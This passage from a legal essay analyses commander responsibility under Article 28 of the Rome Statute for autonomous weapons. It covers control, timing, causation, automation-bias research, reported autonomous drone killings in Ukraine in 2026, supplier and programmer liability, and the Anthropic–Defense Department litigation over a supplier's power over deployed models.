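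The first three rows describe what the commander can do, while the last two describe why the weapon misbehaved. The cause does not determine what the commander can do, since a drone can misinterpret an order while an operator watches it closely or after it has lost contact. If effective control means material ability, a court should look mainly at what the commander could do about the misbehaviour.

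The view on rogue weapons is therefore too simple. Suppose a drone leaves its assigned area and starts searching for its own targets, but its off switch still works. The general can stop the attack immediately, so it would be odd to acquit the general for lack of control.

Buchan and Tsagourias cite the El Mujahedin detachment on this point, but its situation was different. The appeal judges in the Hadžihasanović case thought that the only way to control the detachment would have been to attack it as if it were an enemy force. A general who could stop a rogue drone only by shooting it down would likewise not be in command of it.

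The second row also covers very different weapons. Supervising a weapon is difficult when the operator has ten seconds to cancel an attack, and impossible when the weapon acts within a millisecond. At that speed, the operator has no more control over an attack than if they were out of contact with the weapon. The commander can control such a weapon only by setting limits beforehand or switching the whole system off.

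### When the commander must have control

In the Bemba case, the pre-trial judges held that a commander must have effective control "at least when the crimes were about to be committed", according to the Case Matrix Network. This test is hard to apply to a weapon that loses its link. Suppose a general launches a drone at 10:00, jamming cuts the link at 10:05, and the drone selects a school and attacks it at 10:20. The general had the power to prevent the strike at 10:00, and perhaps at 10:04, but not at 10:20.

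A defence lawyer would say that the crime was "about to be committed" only when the drone found the school, and that the general had already lost control by then. The lawyer could add that the same judges required a strict interpretation of Article 28(a).

The prosecutor could reply that the crime was about to be committed from the moment of launch, because nobody had to do anything more for it to happen. This is reasonable for a 20-minute flight, but much less so for an underwater vehicle that travels for weeks. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of a logic bomb, hidden code that does damage when certain conditions are met. It might go off months after the officer who planted it has moved to another post. They think a successor who learns of the code must try to stop it from activating.

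The prosecutor can give a better answer by relying on the reason for the timing rule. The pre-trial judges were choosing between two opinions on whether commanders must have had control at the time of the crime. That dispute arose at the Yugoslavia tribunal over officers who took command after their troops had committed crimes. The judges were not considering an officer who stayed in command but briefly lost contact. A captain does not normally lose effective control over a patrol that spends an hour in a valley without radio reception, because the soldiers are still following the captain's orders and know they will have to account for what they do.

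Limits set at launch reproduce the first part of that relationship. A drone that keeps to its area, and returns to base if the link fails, is still operating within the general's orders at 10:20. The second part is missing, because the drone does not expect to account for anything. Even so, launch limits can plausibly satisfy the timing rule if they were still working at the time of the strike and the general could have set them to prevent it. The argument is weakest for a weapon that operates for weeks, since its commander cannot know at launch what will be in the area by the end.

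### Causation

If Article 28 requires a causal link, the decisions made at launch become more important. A failure to draw a smaller search area at 10:00 can cause a strike at 10:20, but a failure to watch the screen after 10:05 can't, because there was nothing to see and no way to intervene.

Judges have disagreed about how strong the causal link between a commander's failure and the crimes must be. As Buchan and Tsagourias describe the opinions in Bemba's case, the trial judges thought it enough that the crimes would not have happened without the commander's failure, though they did not treat this as the only possible test. Judge Steiner and the two dissenting appeal judges looked for a "high probability" that proper action would have prevented the crimes. Two judges in the majority on appeal required no causal link.

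The French text of Article 28 offers some support for the last view. It makes commanders responsible for crimes "when" they have not exercised proper control, and has no equivalent of "as a result of". The French and English versions are equally authoritative, so neither settles the matter.

Buchan and Tsagourias would build causation into effective control, so that a commander's failure to prevent a crime he or she was able to prevent would be a sufficient causal link without further proof. Their example is a commander who detects a fault in the code and does not correct it. This approach works when correcting the fault would have prevented the attack, but less well when the commander had only a modest chance of stopping the attack, because it might well have gone ahead anyway.

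### How well people supervise machines

How effectively a supervisor can control a weapon depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion attributed to a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the people who knew most.

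Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot commented on each choice, but its advice was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

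Neither experiment tested trained crews in combat. The second deliberately made the task uncertain, so it was reasonable for participants to doubt their own memories. In both, participants received advice and then decided. Stopping an autonomous weapon may be harder than rejecting advice, because the attack will go ahead unless the supervisor interrupts it.

Training can make this worse. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also found that, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew had the legal authority and the technical means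 to prevent the deaths, but their training made them unlikely to do so.

A prosecutor could use the Patriot case to argue that a commander controls the quality of supervision as well as the weapon, because someone decided how to train that crew. If a general's operators approve everything the machine does, the general may be able to change this by training them to look for false alarms or giving them more time to decide.

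#### Several drones and swarms

Supervision gets harder as one person takes on more weapons. In a 2007 study, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel manage 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and were less aware of what was going on. Better displays may have raised the number of missiles one person can manage since then.

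Julie Adams and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic result in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They estimated the workload of people commanding swarms of more than 100 air and ground robots in a US military research exercise. It often crossed the overload threshold, but the commanders still completed the missions.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different. The swarm commander gave groups of robots general instructions, such as to search a building, and the robots worked out the details, much as a company does under an officer. Checking whether each robot has correctly identified its target is a separate job, and it takes longer as the number of targets grows. Evidence that one person can direct a swarm therefore does not show that the person can prevent mistakes by individual robots.

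### Measuring a person's real share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a human and machine do together. They distinguish a person's role, the duties an organisation assigns, from causal responsibility, the person's actual effect on the outcome. An operator may have full authority to override a weapon and still have little effect on what it attacks.

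The model divides the work into four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. People or machines can perform each step. It then uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The human share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows everything the machine did, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

human share = H(outcome, given the machine's part) ÷ H(outcome)

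Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine recommends attacking half of the objects it sees, and an operator follows its recommendation 95 percent of the time, whether it is to attack or to hold fire. Before anyone knows the recommendation, the uncertainty about whether an attack will follow is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Afterward, about 0.29 bits remain, so the human share is 29 percent. If the operator follows 99 percent of recommendations, the human share drops to 8 percent.

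Douer and Meyer found that the human share is often low even when a person performs major functions. They conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading because they do not show whether the human makes any difference. This is a fair criticism of a law that requires only human approval, and an army could use the measure to compare two designs before buying one.

This measure would be a poor test of effective control. An operator who approves every recommendation has a share of zero, even with plenty of time and the ability to refuse each one. Courts look at what a commander was able to do, and Bemba's trial judges found that he had disciplinary authority regardless of how much he used it. An operator can also score highly with bad judgment. In the example above, one who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 percent.

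The model's other limits matter in court too. It gives an average over many future events, while a trial concerns a particular strike. It assumes that the behaviour of the person and the machine stays constant and that the analyst knows how both perform. It also leaves out timing, which often determines whether a supervisor can stop a weapon.

### The killings near Bakhmut

The ten drones in the reported test near Bakhmut were quadcopters instructed to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report. The Ukrainian side did not repeat the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without further human input.

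The story comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker. Ukraine has not confirmed it and officially says it does not use weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The details are therefore uncertain, but they are specific enough to show what control the launching side would have had.

Until the drones cut the link, the crew could presumably have called them back. The loss of contact was planned, so the crew also chose when to give up that power. After that, only the search area and battery life limited what the drones could attack. An instruction to destroy everything barely restricts the type of target, so protecting civilians depended almost entirely on the choice of area.

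That may have been enough at a front line with only soldiers in the area. In a village, the same settings would have made every resident a target. The prosecutor would then have little need for Article 28, because whoever gave that instruction knowing people lived there would have directed an attack against them.

### The killings in Zaporizhzhia

There is more evidence about the Russian drone that killed a 19-year-old student and two men in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It and similar drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the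 first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

Most of this evidence comes from officials of Ukraine, a party to the war. They showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Still, their account is detailed. The drone's computer was not encrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of target it would recognise.

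If the account is right, the launching side could not have stopped the drone after launch, because it had no communications link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that when a drone is jammed, only decisions made before launch can count towards liability. The same was true of this drone from the moment it took off.

Meduza reports that an operator is believed to set a destination, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks its final target there, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators picked the tanks. In either case, the Russian side chose a petrol station in a city before launch, and could have chosen another place or a time when fewer people were likely to be there.

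The drone may never have selected a target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, reports that the drone crashed into a wall on the way to the petrol station and that its debris killed the three civilians. If so, the fatal error was in navigation, and requiring a person to approve the drone's choice of target would not have prevented the deaths. A pilot with live video, or a higher or more carefully planned route, might have kept the drone clear of the wall.

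The Russian side also had opportunities to stop using the weapon. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and investigators had found similar wreckage before the July attack. The drones came in waves, so a commander could have held back the next one. But because the drones transmit nothing, the commander would have had to learn about their mistakes from Ukrainian reports or from reconnaissance, possibly too late to affect the next wave.

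If a court treated the drone as a subordinate, the commander's control would depend on the launch decision, the route and the power to ground the model. Under the strict reading of the timing rule, the commander had no effective control when the drone hit the wall. Under the more generous reading, the commander might have had it, but the prosecutor would have to show which other setting would have saved the three people.

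Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video showing what happened. If an army also encrypted its drones, it would be harder to prove what limits the army had set. Russia apparently did not encrypt its drones in Zaporizhzhia.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an operator supervises a group of armed drones over a town. Without supervision, the mission would include ten wrongful engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects the law protects. The drones propose a target every 30 seconds and a proper check takes a minute, so the operator can review half the targets when the link is working. The link works 70 percent of the time, and the operator notices 60 percent of the wrongful engagements he or she reviews. Every attempt to stop an attack is assumed to succeed.

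The operator stops a wrongful engagement only if all three steps succeed, so the share stopped is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21, or 21 percent. The operator prevents about two of the ten, and about eight go ahead, even though each of the three rates sounds tolerable by itself.

The table shows what happens if the commander changes one thing, assuming that lawful targets and mistakes are both spread evenly over the area and the mission.

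| Mission | Wrongful engagements without supervision | Share stopped | Wrongful engagements that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10 | 21% | 7.9 |
| A link that never fails | 10 | 30% | 7.0 |
| Half the duration | 5 | 21% | 3.95 |
| Half the area | 5 | 42% | 2.9 |

A perfect radio link helps little, because the operator still has too little time and misses some mistakes. Halving the duration halves the number of mistakes, but the operator still stops the same share of them. Halving the area also halves the number of mistakes, and it doubles the share stopped, because the drones then propose only one target a minute and the operator can review every target when the link is up.

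A smaller or shorter mission reduces wrongful engagements, but it also destroys fewer lawful targets. If the army flies two short missions instead of one long one, the total number of wrongful engagements returns to 7.9, unless the commander updates the plan between them. Two missions that each cover half the area would result in 5.8 wrongful engagements, which is still fewer than under the original plan.

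The 70 percent figure could also be misleading. If the enemy jams the link mainly where the fighting is heaviest, the link might be up for 70 percent of the flight but only 40 percent of the engagements. The operator would then stop 12 percent of the mistakes. A commander needs to know how often the link is up during engagements to judge how much control the operator has.

No court has set a numerical threshold for effective control, and a court would not decide a case on an average 21 percent chance of stopping a strike. The operator's chance would be zero if the records showed that the link was down during the strike, but 60 percent if they showed that the link was up and the operator had a full minute to stop it.

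The numbers matter more for causation. Suppose the general sent the drones out without an operator, and one of them hit a school. If nothing more is known about the strike, an operator would have had a 21 percent chance of preventing it, well below the "high probability" some judges require. Even a 60 percent chance would leave a reasonable doubt. But if the school was in the half of the town that the general could have left out of the search area, an area limit that worked would almost certainly have prevented the strike.

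## Who has control when several people share it

The general in the last example may not have been the person who set the search area. Unit commanders, operators, programmers and suppliers all have some power over an autonomous weapon, and any of them might have been able to prevent the strike on the school. A prosecutor using Article 28 has to work out which of them, if any, had effective control.

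### Several superiors for one crime

Since effective control need not be exclusive, several superiors can be held responsible for the same crime. Suppose a major lends a soldier to a colonel's task force, and the soldier kills a prisoner. The major can still bring the soldier before a court-martial, and the colonel can give the soldier orders. Both may have effective control, and a court can convict both for failing to prevent or punish the killing.

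Buchan and Tsagourias write that the law apportions responsibility among parallel commanders according to how much control each had at the time. The prosecutor has to prove every element of Article 28 against each accused separately, so this can't mean that a commander with a third of the control is a third guilty. The level of control affects which measures a court can expect of a commander, and perhaps the sentence.

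Dividing up the work can also leave nobody with enough control. If one officer receives a drone's video and another holds the stop command, the first may see a mistake but be unable to warn the second in time. A prosecutor cannot add the two officers' powers together, because courts look at what each accused was able to do. But the superior of both officers could have put them in the same room, and may therefore be the only person who had effective control.

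Most senior commanders act through other people, and this alone does not reduce their control. Buchan and Tsagourias list intermediaries as a sign of missing control only if the intermediaries prevent the commander from exercising it. A general controls a platoon partly through the captain who passes on the general's orders. If the captain blocks those orders, the general still has control as long as the general can replace or bypass the captain, as Bemba did when he bypassed his own general staff.

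### Programmers inside and outside the chain of command

Buchan and Tsagourias apply this reasoning to programmers, who write a weapon's code before launch and often update it while the weapon is in use. In their view, whether a programmer interrupts the commander's control depends largely on whether the programmer belongs to the chain of command.

Programmers inside the chain of command normally support the commander. They keep the weapon working, report on what it is doing and adjust it when the commander wants a change. Buchan and Tsagourias think the programmers' work would interrupt the commander's control only in exceptional circumstances. They also think these programmers are very unlikely to have effective control themselves, because they do not decide when to launch the weapon, which targets have priority or when to withdraw it. The programmers have influence, but even strong influence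 is not enough for effective control.

A programmer outside the chain of command may occasionally count as a commander. Suppose a contractor writes the scenarios that govern how a weapon behaves, such as which of two vehicles it attacks first. The commander chooses when and where to use the weapon and relies on the contractor's work without questioning it. Buchan and Tsagourias say that both may then have effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the weapon. They limit this to very exceptional cases and to the programmer who makes the final programming decisions. They exclude junior programmers, developers, manufacturers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use, though other law, such as the law on compensation for harm, may apply to them.

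The distinction is sensible for programmers inside the chain but harder to defend for those outside it. An army programmer and a contractor may write exactly the same code and so have the same technical power over the weapon. The army programmer also has a superior who can overrule that code, but since more than one person can have control, having a superior doesn't prove that the programmer has no control. The real difference between the two cases is that one commander checks the programming and the other does not. A commander's failure to ask questions is a good reason to blame the commander, but a weak reason to treat the contractor as a commander.

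The contractor is also harder to classify as a superior. The Čelebići judges required some formal or informal hierarchy between the accused and the perpetrator, and a contractor who only sends files to a base is not part of one. Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that the hierarchy is between the contractor and the weapon. But that would mean writing a weapon's instructions is enough to create a hierarchy, and it is then hard to explain why the army programmer is not in one too.

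### Developers and procurement officers as commanders

Scharf and Bazzy, who want courts to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate", would count far more people as commanders. They argue that the chain of command no longer runs only through military ranks, and that developers, operators and procurement officers each act as a de facto commander over a different layer of the system.

Their argument is strongest for the people who decide what the software looks for. When a system such as Lavender filters names before an officer sees them, its training data and threshold already determine much of the outcome. Scharf and Bazzy give the example of a developer who trains a model mostly on images of people of color, in the prejudiced belief that they are more likely to be terrorists. That developer may affect more strikes than any officer in the field.

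However, this describes influence. Scharf and Bazzy themselves write of people "who influence how these systems operate", and the Čelebići judges had already refused to accept even substantial influence as control. The clearest case is a procurement officer who signed for the software a year ago. That officer usually cannot recall the software, suspend a strike or discipline the analyst who approved the strike.

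They could reply that the rule on influence comes from cases about people, and that a program cannot ignore its code the way a fighter can ignore a powerful politician's advice. That is true, and a programmer may therefore determine a machine's behaviour more completely than an officer determines a soldier's. But the code that determines how a drone classifies a lorry does not determine whether or where anybody launches the drone. The reply would also imply that the designer of a guided missile is its commander.

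Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal, accessory liability, suits suppliers better. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes committed during an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges found that he had knowingly made a significant contribution, including weapons, to the group responsible. A company that kept sending updates to an army while knowing that it used drones to hunt civilians would be in a similar position. But this form of liability, under Article 25(3)(d), requires a group with a common criminal purpose, so it does not cover a company whose customer meant to hit enemy lorries.

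### Anthropic, the Pentagon and a supplier's hold over its model

A supplier that could change or disable a weapon during an operation would have some control over it, not just influence. One issue in two American lawsuits in 2026 was whether the AI company Anthropic had that kind of power. Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose language model that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

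The Defense Department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, partly because it thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He added that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operational decisions.

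On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and did not meet the requirements of the law the government had used, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The court's findings about the technology are the most useful part of the case here:

- Once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot see what users ask it.
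- A deployed model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for operations.
- The limits on use exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.
- The claim about an approval role came from a meeting in December 2025. By Michael's account, Anthropic said the department would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits.

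By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It argued instead that it could not trust the company.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude. They accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*,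 the majority thought the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it.

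The judges applied American procurement, administrative and constitutional law. Criminal responsibility was not at issue, so they had no reason to consider whether a supplier could be a commander under Article 28.

The rulings also do not conflict on that question. A defence ministry may reasonably refuse to buy from a company because of a small chance that a future model will misbehave, but a prosecutor has to prove that the accused could actually have prevented or punished a particular crime. According to the California court's findings, Anthropic could decide how to train its next model and which contract terms to accept. That resembles Perišić's power over officers' salaries and contracts, which did not amount to effective control.

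Whether a supplier has control could be harder to decide if it ran the software on its own servers and could cut it off during a mission. The supplier would then have the material ability to stop a strike, but the staff officer with the stop button had that too, and neither has anyone who obeys them. The supplier might weaken the commander's control more than it gained control itself, since the commander could lose the ability to monitor the weapon or order it to stop when that was needed.

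The commander's control over a sealed model is also limited. An officer who dislikes how it behaves cannot correct it, and can only restrict it, stop using it or wait for the supplier to train another. But the most important powers before an attack are those to restrict the model and to stop using it, and the army keeps both.

### A software update that changes the targets

Suppose an army uses autonomous drones against lorries that carry rocket launchers. Crews have started hiding the launchers under tarpaulins, so the drones' supplier trains a new version of the recognition software. The numbers here are invented. The old version finds half of the launchers and mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a target. The new version finds 80 percent but mistakes one in 100. If the drones examine 50 civilian lorries a day, they will mistakenly attack one about every two days instead of every 20.

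The company releases the update on Monday morning with a test report that includes both error rates. A programmer in the army's software unit installs it that evening. On Tuesday a unit commander sends the drones to the road, and one of them destroys a lorry carrying grain under a tarpaulin, killing the driver. The operator had 12 seconds to stop the attack and saw nothing wrong.

| Person | How this person could have prevented the strike | Whom this person could have punished |
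|---|---|---|
| General | Require tests before every update, or keep the new version off roads with civilian traffic | The unit commander, the operator and the army programmer |
| Unit commander | Choose another road, or ask for the old version | The operator |
| Operator | Stop the drone within 12 seconds | Nobody |
| Army programmer | Refuse the update or reverse it before launch | Nobody |
| Company engineer | Make the software more cautious before its release | Nobody |
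| Company manager | Hold back the update | The engineer |

Everyone in the table could have prevented the strike at some point, but that doesn't make them all superiors. If the company cannot access the software once the army has installed it, the engineer's power to prevent the strike ended on Monday evening, which is too early to satisfy the rule on when a commander must have control.

#### Effective command and control

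The phrase "effective command and control" in Article 28(a) fits the general and the unit commander, who hold their positions by appointment. The general commands everyone in the army's part of the chain. The unit commander commands the operator but not the programmer, who belongs to another unit.

If everyone made an honest mistake, a prosecutor could use Article 28 only if the court accepted the drone as a subordinate. The case against the two commanders would then be fairly strong, since the general could have kept the new version off the road and the unit commander could have sent the drones elsewhere. The programmer's work would not have interrupted their control, because either could have learned the error rates by asking.

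The general's position would be no better if he or she had allowed the company to install updates automatically. Buchan and Tsagourias think commanders may give such permission in advance but must exclude updates that could make the weapon less able to comply with the law of war. The company would then have more power over the drone, and might be able to change the software on Tuesday morning, but the general could have withdrawn the permission at any time.

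#### Effective authority and control

The phrase "effective authority and control" matters when someone outside the formal chain of command gives or takes orders. Suppose the company's engineer works at the base and in practice does whatever the unit commander says. The engineer knows that local farmers cover their lorries with tarpaulins, wants to kill the farmers, and changes the software so that the drones will attack them. The engineer has committed a war crime. The commander does not formally command the engineer, but may have effective authority and control because the engineer regularly obeys the commander's orders. If the commander should have known about the plan and did nothing, a court could convict the commander under Article 28(a) without treating the drone as a subordinate.

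If the engineer works at the company's offices and takes no orders from the army, the engineer's manager has this authority and the unit commander does not. The manager can give the engineer binding instructions and can dismiss them. The manager would normally be a civilian superior under Article 28(b), which requires more than showing that the superior "should have known".

If the engineer also ordered the drone launches and the crew always obeyed, the engineer might be acting as a military commander and have effective authority and control over the crew. That authority and control would come from the crew's obedience, not from writing the update.

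#### After the strike

The power to respond is divided too. The general can order an investigation, return to the old version or ground the drones, but only the company may be able to retrain the software. If repairing a weapon counts as repressing crimes, as Buchan and Tsagourias propose, the supplier holds part of the power to repress them. The general can still stop the next attack if the army has kept a copy of the old version.

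That copy would also help investigators establish causation. If the new version misidentifies every lorry that the old one does, there is a 90 percent chance that the old version would not have attacked the driver's lorry. If the drone saved its images, investigators need not rely on this average. They can run both versions on the pictures of the grain lorry and see whether the old software would have attacked it.
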